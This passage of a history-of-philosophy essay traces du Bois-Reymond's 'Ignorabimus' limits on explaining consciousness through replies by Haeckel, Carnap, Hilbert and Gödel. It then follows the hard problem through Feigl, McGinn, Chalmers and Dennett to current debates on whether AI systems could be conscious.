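In his sixth verdict, du Bois-Reymond retreated from his 1872 claim that even complete knowledge of the brain would not explain memory or the association of ideas. He now thought that a creature with sensations probably needs only memory and the ability to generalise to reach the higher stages of thought. In his view, the development of mind in animals and children partly fills the gap between sensation and thought, and explaining what remains is a different kind of problem from explaining sensation. He admitted that he listed this riddle without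 full conviction. The concession also completes his reply to Strauss, since it means that reason adds no new barrier after sensation.

### Free will and a world in reverse

Du Bois-Reymond devoted much of the 1880 lecture to free will but did not take a side. If energy is conserved and each state of the brain follows mechanically from the one before, its molecules can fall in only one way, like dice that have left the cup. He thought people accept this easily in small matters, such as which boot Caesar puts on first, but less easily when the course of history depends on the choice, as it did at the Rubicon. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet had shown that a city produces about the same number of thieves and murderers every year, and du Bois-Reymond found it painful to think that we are not criminals only because others drew the black lots for us.

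Three French mathematicians had tried to make room for freedom within mechanics. Antoine-Augustin Cournot and Adhémar de Saint-Venant argued that the force needed to trigger a movement could be zero. Joseph Boussinesq described a particle that slides up a frictionless cone with exactly enough speed to come to rest on the tip. He held that the equations do not determine what happens next, so an immaterial "guiding principle" could send the particle down any side without using energy. Du Bois-Reymond answered the argument about triggers with the example of a crow that sets off an avalanche by beating its wings. The force of the wingbeat is negligible compared with that of the falling snow, but it is not zero, and a force below a certain threshold would not start the avalanche. He treated Boussinesq's particle as an ordinary case of unstable balance, in which the particle also needs a push to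 move.

He was right about the crow but judged the cone too quickly. For certain idealised surfaces, the equations of motion allow a particle either to stay where it is or to start moving without any push. Laplace's mind could not calculate the future of such a particle, but this gives little support to free will, because nothing in the equations indicates that a mind makes the choice.

Boussinesq had also raised an old puzzle about what would happen if every particle in the universe suddenly reversed its velocity. History would run backwards, with the hen returning to the egg and the tree shrinking into its seed. Du Bois-Reymond wondered what people would feel while their brain molecules retraced their paths. If a mental state depended only on the positions of atoms, the old states would return in reverse order, and the opposite of what a person wanted would happen just before each act of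 will. He then dismissed the puzzle, partly because friction turns visible motion into heat, which would not turn back into the same motion.

That objection contradicts his own definition of nature as atoms moving under forces that do not change with time. Heat is a motion of atoms under this definition, so an exact reversal would also undo the friction. Josef Loschmidt had used such a reversal in 1876 to question Ludwig Boltzmann's mechanical theory of heat. Du Bois-Reymond could have made better use of the reversed world, since Laplace's mind could calculate every motion in it and still not know what anyone there felt, if they felt anything.

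Haeckel answered the list almost twenty years later, after du Bois-Reymond's death. In *The Riddle of the Universe*, Haeckel (1900) disclaimed any perfect solution but was confident about all seven riddles. He argued that his concept of a single substance resolved the three insoluble ones, that evolution explained life, design and reason, and that free will was an illusion that needed no explanation. This left one riddle, the nature of substance itself. Because he had made feeling a property of this substance, that riddle contained both of du Bois-Reymond's original limits.

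### Surrender or defence of science

Haeckel's accusation of 1874 persisted in many later accounts, which treat the *Ignorabimus* as German science's surrender of its claim to explain the world and as the start of a pessimism from which German liberalism never recovered. Gabriel Finkelstein argues instead that du Bois-Reymond was a lifelong opponent of obscurantism, both in the Catholic and conservative right and in a left that expected science to bring about a new age. In his reading, du Bois-Reymond showed faith in reason by admitting that science cannot explain consciousness.

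The behaviour of du Bois-Reymond's religious critics supports Finkelstein. In 1884 du Bois-Reymond reported that Catholics were attacking him openly and Protestants covertly. He said they had finally understood the later part of the Leipzig lecture, where he says that the mind depends on the brain, and were mostly attacking that. The Breslau theologian Theodor Weber wrote a 266-page book about him and called counting human beings as simply part of nature one of the most monstrous blunders in the history of science. In 1883, after du Bois-Reymond had praised Darwin before the Academy, the Catholic newspaper *Germania* accused him of a "bestial doctrine". Finkelstein records that pastors reproached him for materialism, antisemites threatened him, and someone returned his photograph with "Look at this ape!" written on the back. Du Bois-Reymond did not want to be the Church's ally either. In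 a preface of 1881 he told readers who disliked his scepticism to try supernaturalism, but warned them that science stops where supernaturalism begins.

All this is good evidence of what du Bois-Reymond intended but weaker evidence of how the lecture affected German culture, because readers could use it for purposes he rejected. Pecere notes that Christian apologists and even the occultist Rudolf Steiner welcomed it as a confession of science's weakness, while the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey took it as a reason to separate the principles of the human sciences from those of the natural sciences. Finkelstein can be right about du Bois-Reymond's intentions even if some of the pessimists learned their pessimism from the lecture.

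### Carnap's pseudo-problem

Around 1900, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued that du Bois-Reymond's limits belonged only to the mechanical picture of nature and would disappear with it. He wanted to replace atoms with energy as the basic concept of science. He was right to challenge the mechanical picture, since the whole proof rests on a mechanical definition of knowledge. But his replacement did not help, because we can't tell whether something hurts from a quantity of energy any more than from the position of an atom.

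Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, regarded the question of why brain processes and experiences run in parallel as a pseudo-problem of metaphysics. In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World", 1928), he tried to define every concept of science step by step from elementary experiences. Physical things and minds are both constructed from this same material in his system, so they are not two separate realms. Science can investigate which brain process accompanies which experience, but Carnap held that even someone with the complete list could not state in scientific concepts the question of why the two run in parallel.

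Du Bois-Reymond and Carnap agreed that no observation could answer the question. From this, du Bois-Reymond concluded that we will never know the answer, whereas Carnap concluded that the question is meaningless and so has no answer. Carnap's conclusion also requires the premise that a question has meaning only if science could in principle settle it. But someone whose face hurts can ask why this motion of molecules hurts when another does not, and seems to understand the question perfectly well. A theory that calls the question meaningless therefore needs stronger support than the fact that nobody can answer it.

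### Hilbert, Gödel and the limits of proof

The best-known reply came from the mathematician David Hilbert. In 1900 he presented a list of open problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris and told his colleagues that they could find every solution by pure thinking, "for in mathematics there is no ignorabimus". He counted a proof of impossibility as a solution, as when mathematicians proved, after two thousand years of attempts, that the circle cannot be squared with ruler and compass.

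In September 1930, Hilbert spoke in Königsberg to the society that had heard du Bois-Reymond in Leipzig and Nägeli in Munich, and he now denied that there was any *Ignorabimus* in natural science either. He cited the philosopher Auguste Comte, who had declared that we would never learn what the stars are made of, shortly before Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked it out from their light. Hilbert ended with "We must know, we shall know", which is close to Nägeli's formula. Comte's mistake is a fair warning against predicting what science will never learn, but he had thought that the necessary data were out of reach, whereas du Bois-Reymond granted Laplace's mind all the data and argued that they would not be enough.

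One day before Hilbert's address, at another meeting in the same city, the young logician Kurt Gödel had mentioned a result that undermined part of Hilbert's programme. Hilbert wanted a formal system, with fixed axioms and mechanical rules of proof, that could prove or refute every mathematical statement. He also wanted to prove by elementary means that the system was free of contradictions. Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement of arithmetic can express facts about provability. He constructed a statement that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. If the system proved this statement, the statement would be false, so a system that proves only truths cannot prove it. The statement is therefore true, and the system cannot refute it either.

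Gödel showed that every consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list has a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. He also showed that no such system can prove its own consistency. These results ended Hilbert's hope for one complete system and ruled out the kind of consistency proof he sought. They did not refute his belief that mathematicians can solve every problem, because a stronger system can prove the statement that the first one leaves open. The stronger system has an undecided statement of its own, but Gödel's theorem does not identify any mathematical question that must remain unanswered in every system.

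Gödel's theorem does not support du Bois-Reymond against Hilbert, because it concerns what follows from given axioms, and du Bois-Reymond was asking what makes an event intelligible. Gödel's undecided statement is about numbers, like the statements that the system does prove, and can be decided by adding another axiom of the same sort. Du Bois-Reymond claimed that no further fact about moving atoms would help explain sensation. One could add laws to physics that assign a sensation to each brain state, and then derive every pain from them. He would have replied that such laws only record the connection without explaining it, and no theorem about arithmetic can show whether he was right to demand an explanation.

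## From the hard problem to the question of conscious machines

Carnap had dismissed the question of why experience accompanies brain processes as a pseudo-problem, but Herbert Feigl, another member of the Vienna Circle, took it up again in the United States. In 1958 he imagined an "autocerebroscope", a device that would let people watch the currents in their own brains while having the accompanying experiences. Someone with toothache might see a certain pattern on the screen whenever the tooth hurt. Feigl thought that such observations could support the hypothesis that the pain and the brain process are one thing, which a physiologist knows through instruments and the patient knows from within, as a "raw feel".

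Pecere reads this as a challenge to the *Ignorabimus*, though Feigl admitted that no plausible theory of the correlations was in sight and wrote of devices that might exist in a thousand years. If Feigl is right, the brain does not produce pain as a further effect, so it doesn't matter that no energy is left over to produce it. The philosopher David Papineau makes the related point that anyone who asks how the brain "gives rise to" consciousness has already assumed that they are two things. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is something else, but H2O does not give rise to water, because H2O is water.

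Du Bois-Reymond's example of the chord and the red-hot iron does not depend on this assumption. His mathematician knows every motion in both brains and still cannot tell which experience is pleasant. By contrast, someone who knew every motion of H2O molecules could work out that they form a liquid that freezes and boils. Feigl can answer that we may know one thing under two descriptions without being able to derive either from the other. We would then have to accept that a certain motion is a pain without understanding why it is not a pleasure. The autocerebroscope would not show whether the pain and the brain process were one thing, because it would display the same patterns if they were two things that always occurred together. Du Bois-Reymond had suggested that Leibniz's two clocks might be one clock, but saw no way to find out.

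### McGinn and minds of another kind

In 1989 Colin McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness but that humans cannot form a concept of it. He thought we could not discover this property through our senses, which represent things in space, because no spatial property could link the brain to consciousness. He thought we could not discover it through introspection either, because introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. This view is now called mysterianism.

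McGinn began his article with Huxley's remark about Aladdin's lamp. In a later essay, *The Deep Problem of Consciousness*, he writes that he knew nothing of the wider Victorian discussion when he wrote the article and was surprised to discover it. He cites Tyndall and the psychiatrist Charles Mercier, who reported in 1888 that most authorities believed we "never shall and never can know" what links mind and brain. McGinn blames behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, for making people forget the problem. He does not mention du Bois-Reymond, even though Mercier's phrase is almost a translation of *Ignorabimus*.

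The philosopher Michael Tye has equated McGinn's view with du Bois-Reymond's. Pecere objects that McGinn is closer to Tyndall, who said we lack the "intellectual organ" for passing from brain to consciousness. Du Bois-Reymond's limit comes from what a mechanical explanation contains, so it applies even to Laplace's mind, whereas McGinn allows that a creature with different concepts could find the answer easy.

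Pecere is right about the argument from sensation, but du Bois-Reymond and McGinn differ less than they seem to. Laplace's mind is a human mind with vastly more information and calculating power. Du Bois-Reymond showed at most that such a mind would fail to explain consciousness, so a creature that thought in other concepts might still succeed. When he discussed matter and force, he also blamed our inability to imagine anything we have not experienced, which is close to McGinn's diagnosis. He suspected that whoever understood the nature of matter might also see how it can think. McGinn asserts that a hidden property explains this, whereas du Bois-Reymond only called the idea the simplest hypothesis.

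### Chalmers and the step to metaphysics

David Chalmers introduced the hard problem in a talk at Tucson in 1994 and published it the following year. He distinguished it from the "easy" problems of explaining what the brain does, such as how it tells stimuli apart, controls behaviour and produces reports about its own states. He writes on his website that conventional methods cannot explain the hard problem and that it needs a new, nonreductive kind of explanation, which would not try to derive experience from physics. Du Bois-Reymond had made a similar distinction by 1880, when he conceded that rational thought might be explicable once sensation exists.

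One of Chalmers's later arguments is very close to the lecture. It has three premises:

1. Physics describes the world only in terms of structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
2. Someone who reasons from truths of this kind can reach only more truths of the same kind.
3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.

It follows that nobody can deduce the truths about consciousness from physics. Pecere considers this logically identical to du Bois-Reymond's 1872 argument, with "truths" in place of "facts". Chalmers's version is less vulnerable to objection, however, because his physics includes fields and quantum states as well as particles. Ostwald could object that du Bois-Reymond's limit would disappear along with the mechanics of atoms, but Chalmers's limit would survive any new physics that still gave us equations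 for how things are arranged and how they change.

Chalmers concludes that materialism is false. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argues that a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without experience, is logically possible, much as Lange had imagined a whole world of automata. If so, the physical facts do not guarantee that anyone is conscious, so consciousness must be something in addition to them. He also mentions Laplace's demon, which could know every physical fact and still have no reductive explanation of experience.

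Pecere says that du Bois-Reymond would have accepted all of Chalmers's premises and still declined to draw a metaphysical conclusion. That can't be quite right, because if experience exists, if it does not follow logically from the physical facts, and if materialism requires that it should, then materialism is false. To stay neutral, du Bois-Reymond has to withhold assent from at least one of these claims. He claimed that the connection between motion and sensation is unintelligible "for our understanding", which does not imply that the motion could occur without the sensation. Many materialists now also accept that we can't understand the connection, without concluding that consciousness isn't physical. Chalmers mockingly calls those who say that consciousness must somehow be physical, but have no idea how, "don't have a clue" materialists.

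Neil Tennant (2007) sees du Bois-Reymond as a materialist who holds that the mind depends on matter but cannot be reduced to it. Pecere replies that du Bois-Reymond could not be a materialist in any strict sense, because he thought we do not know what matter is. Du Bois-Reymond expected a physical copy of Caesar to have Caesar's feelings, so Tennant seems right about what he believed, but Pecere seems right about how much he claimed to have proved. Chalmers takes seriously a view that connects du Bois-Reymond's two limits. If physics describes only how matter behaves, matter may have an inner nature that physics leaves out, and this nature may be what makes experience possible. Chalmers lists this view, called Russellian monism, among the alternatives to materialism. Feigl's raw feels were a version of it. Du Bois-Reymond thought such a hypothesis pointless to discuss.

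Chalmers wrote in 2020 that "really definitive statements" of the problem did not appear until the 1860s, and he named Huxley's genie, Tyndall's chasm and du Bois-Reymond's *Ignorabimus* as the classic ones. The passage probably comes from his article *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, published that year. The psychotherapist Joshua Richardson quotes it to Finkelstein in an interview that Awais Aftab published as *Emil du Bois-Reymond & Ignorance in Science*.

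Finkelstein complains in the interview that academic philosophers keep rediscovering old ideas and presenting them as their own, perhaps without knowing it. McGinn's account of his own ignorance supports this complaint. Pecere describes a route by which the problem could have reached later philosophers. Carnap and Feigl knew the controversy and brought its questions to America, and Feigl's identity theory goes back through Moritz Schlick to the German philosopher Alois Riehl. This does not show that any later philosopher took the problem from du Bois-Reymond, and someone could have arrived at it independently from Locke and Leibniz.

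Chalmers does not share the *Ignorabimus* itself. In Scientific American's *David Chalmers Thinks the Hard Problem Is Really Hard*, he says he would be happy if in 50 or 100 years there were at least some serious mathematical theories of consciousness that fit the data. Such theories would contain laws connecting physical processes with experiences, which du Bois-Reymond would not have accepted as explanations. Chalmers is willing to treat some of these laws as basic, as physicists do with fundamental laws.

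### Denying that there is a hard problem

Daniel Dennett compares believers in the hard problem with vitalists who insist that life itself is still unexplained after biologists have explained growth, reproduction and metabolism. Chalmers's answer, discussed in the blog post *Chalmers Again* (2019), is that discovering the mechanisms settled the vitalists' doubts, but the hard problem remains even if we grant that mechanisms can do everything a conscious person does. In *Moving forward on the problem of consciousness*, Chalmers adds that we observe only the structure and function of external objects, so we have no reason to suppose that anything else about them needs explaining, whereas with consciousness we start from the experience itself.

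Deniers can make a better argument from du Bois-Reymond's physics. If physical causes fully determine every motion in a speaker's brain and mouth, Laplace's mind could have calculated in advance every sound du Bois-Reymond made in Leipzig, including the sentence in which he called pain and the smell of a rose undeniable facts. The calculation would not include any sensations. A complete explanation of why people believe in the hard problem might therefore not require experience, and deniers conclude that once we have explained the belief, nothing more needs explaining. Chalmers calls the task of explaining the belief the "meta-problem", and he thinks it is worth solving whichever side is right.

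The obvious reply is that du Bois-Reymond did not have to hear himself say he was in pain to conclude that he was. To get rid of the hard problem, one has to claim that pain only seems to hurt, and it is difficult to say what such a pain would lack. Those who deny the hard problem answer that "seeming" is just something else the brain does when it represents its own states. The two sides then disagree about the fact from which du Bois-Reymond began, and learning more about the brain will not change either side's mind.

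Some neuroscientists avoid the dispute by requiring less of a theory of consciousness. Gerald Edelman traced consciousness to a shifting core of interacting neurons, and the philosopher John Searle objected that this did not show how neurons cause experience. Edelman replied that it is enough to explain which neural differences underlie which differences in experience, just as physics need not explain why there is something rather than nothing. Pecere sees du Bois-Reymond's conception of science in this reply, but Edelman expected the mystery to disappear as the mechanisms became clearer.

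### McClelland's agnosticism about AI

Writers on machine consciousness rarely mention du Bois-Reymond. One explicit link appears in the interview that Aftab published, where Richardson suggests that debates about ChatGPT and language models echo the lecture. Finkelstein responds with his complaint about philosophers and does not discuss machines.

Huxley is more often cited as a forerunner than du Bois-Reymond. Huxley coined the word "agnostic", and McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, quotes him on both agnosticism and the genie without mentioning du Bois-Reymond. McClelland imagines a "Challenger-AI" that works on the same principles as current systems but has all the features that leading scientific theories treat as signs of consciousness. According to one of these theories, global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it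 available to many specialised processes at once. In a well-known experiment, people who concentrate on basketball players fail to notice a gorilla among them. On this theory, they miss it because their brains did not broadcast the image of the gorilla to these processes.

Such experiments cannot show whether broadcasting would be enough outside a living brain. McClelland calls this obstacle an epistemic wall. Some people get past it by assuming that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and others by assuming that consciousness requires biology. He thinks neither side has evidence for its assumption, because no theory explains why any process, computational or biological, should come with experience. He therefore recommends taking no view, not even a cautious one, on whether a Challenger-AI would be conscious. He still thinks we can deny that the language models of his day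 are conscious, because the human writing they learned from explains their talk of feelings.

McClelland also allows us to attribute consciousness to chimpanzees, and here the wall is most open to question. If we do not know why human brains are conscious, we do not know which of our similarities to other animals matter. The neuroscientist Megan Peters, whom he cites, thinks the evidence simply weakens as creatures become less like us. McClelland's reply has some force, because the rival theories agree about a chimpanzee, which shares both our biology and much of our brain's organisation, but disagree about a machine that has only the organisation. But an octopus, whose nervous system is arranged very differently from ours, already falls somewhere in between.

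McClelland distinguishes "soft" agnosticism, the view that we do not know, from "hard" agnosticism, the view that we cannot know. He calls his own view "hard-ish" because the obstacles are serious and may be permanent, but many explanations seemed impossible in principle until someone found them. This puts him between *ignoramus* and *Ignorabimus*, though he does not make the comparison himself. Du Bois-Reymond thought he had proved that more knowledge would not help, but his proof covers only explanations in terms of moving atoms, so McClelland's more modest verdict is easier to defend.

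The two men also ask different questions. Du Bois-Reymond took it for granted that people and animals feel and asked why, whereas McClelland asks which things feel. In the revised lecture, Laplace's mind can learn from experience which motions go with which sensations, so it could answer McClelland's question for creatures like those it has learned from. But it still would not understand why the motions and sensations go together, so it could not tell whether the same pairings hold in silicon.

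The lecture also raises a difficulty for McClelland's ethical proposal. He thinks that what matters morally is whether experiences feel good or bad, and that, without knowing whether a machine is conscious, we might find out how its states would feel if it were. We could then avoid building machines whose states would be unpleasant. But du Bois-Reymond's mathematician could not tell the chord from the hot iron without prior experience of how people react to pain. One could call a machine's state painful because the machine works to avoid it, but we learned from organisms that avoidance goes with pain. This inference faces the same epistemic wall that McClelland says blocks inferences about consciousness.

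### Why an unexplained experience may still exist

Du Bois-Reymond's argument does not rule out a conscious machine, because it applies to human brains as much as to computers. Humans feel pain even though we cannot explain how, so the lack of an explanation is no reason to deny that something feels. He even expected one manufactured being, the artificial Caesar, to be conscious. But that Caesar was an atom-for-atom copy of a man, and du Bois-Reymond does not say in the lecture whether a different material that performed the same functions would also feel.

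Chalmers argues that a silicon brain organised like a human one would be conscious. In a thought experiment that he summarises in his *papers on consciousness*, surgeons gradually replace someone's neurons with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour and reports stay the same. If the finished silicon brain had no experience, the person's experience must have faded or vanished along the way, while they went on sincerely describing bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers finds it very implausible that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that the organisation of the brain determines what it experiences.

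Chalmers can hold that a machine with the right organisation would be conscious and also that zombies are logically possible, because he thinks that in our world laws of nature connect that organisation with experience. Critics fairly object that his argument assumes its conclusion, since if silicon cannot support experience, a person with a silicon brain would mistakenly report having experiences. Still, Chalmers shows that someone can consider consciousness inexplicable in physical terms and also expect some machines to have it.

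### Seth, Block and Tononi against Fleming

In October 2026, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, with Block and Tononi, published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature*. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is, and that researchers should treat it as not conscious by default. According to Fleming's *Unconscious by default?* (2026), they give three reasons: intelligence is different from consciousness, computation may not be enough for consciousness, and some theories hold that consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Seth had already developed the second argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he also describes psychological biases that lead people to overestimate the chance of conscious AI.

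Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, objects mainly to the first argument. Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly that it covers performing any function. They can then count any ability a machine turns out to have as more intelligence, and never as evidence of consciousness. Yet scientists have learned about human consciousness by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and have linked it to functions such as monitoring one's own mental states. Fleming thinks the definition rules out conscious AI before anyone has done an experiment.

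Neither side argues from the 1872 lecture, but the lecture can help separate two claims in their dispute. Like Seth and colleagues, du Bois-Reymond distinguished performing a function from feeling something. Given this distinction, a machine's performance does not prove that it feels. The further claim that the machine probably feels nothing depends on Seth and colleagues' other two arguments. Block's own earlier work makes that claim harder to defend. In 2015, according to Pecere, Block argued that even if only matter exists, there may be no physical explanation of what differently built creatures with the same experience have in common. If we do not know what that is, it is hard to be confident that silicon lacks it.

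Seth and his co-authors can still point out that every being we know to be conscious is alive. Du Bois-Reymond reasoned this way when he refused to believe in a world-soul until someone showed him its nervous system and blood supply. That is a sensible reason to doubt a claim that lacks evidence, but it can't show that consciousness requires life, because until recently living things were the only candidates anyone could study.

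Fleming would let experiments determine whether capacities such as planning and imagination depend on overlooked biological details, and he sees no reason to assume that engineers could never reproduce those details in silicon. He accepts that fluent language can fool us, but expects researchers to expose imitations of consciousness as they expose a chess program that fails when someone adds a row to the board. He also doubts that moral status must follow from consciousness, and suggests that it may rest on the frailty and bodily needs of living things.

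Fleming compares consciousness with life. Biologists stopped looking for a vital spark once they understood the mechanisms of living things, and he thinks our concept of consciousness may change in a similar way in the longer term. Du Bois-Reymond accepted this reasoning about life but rejected it for sensation.
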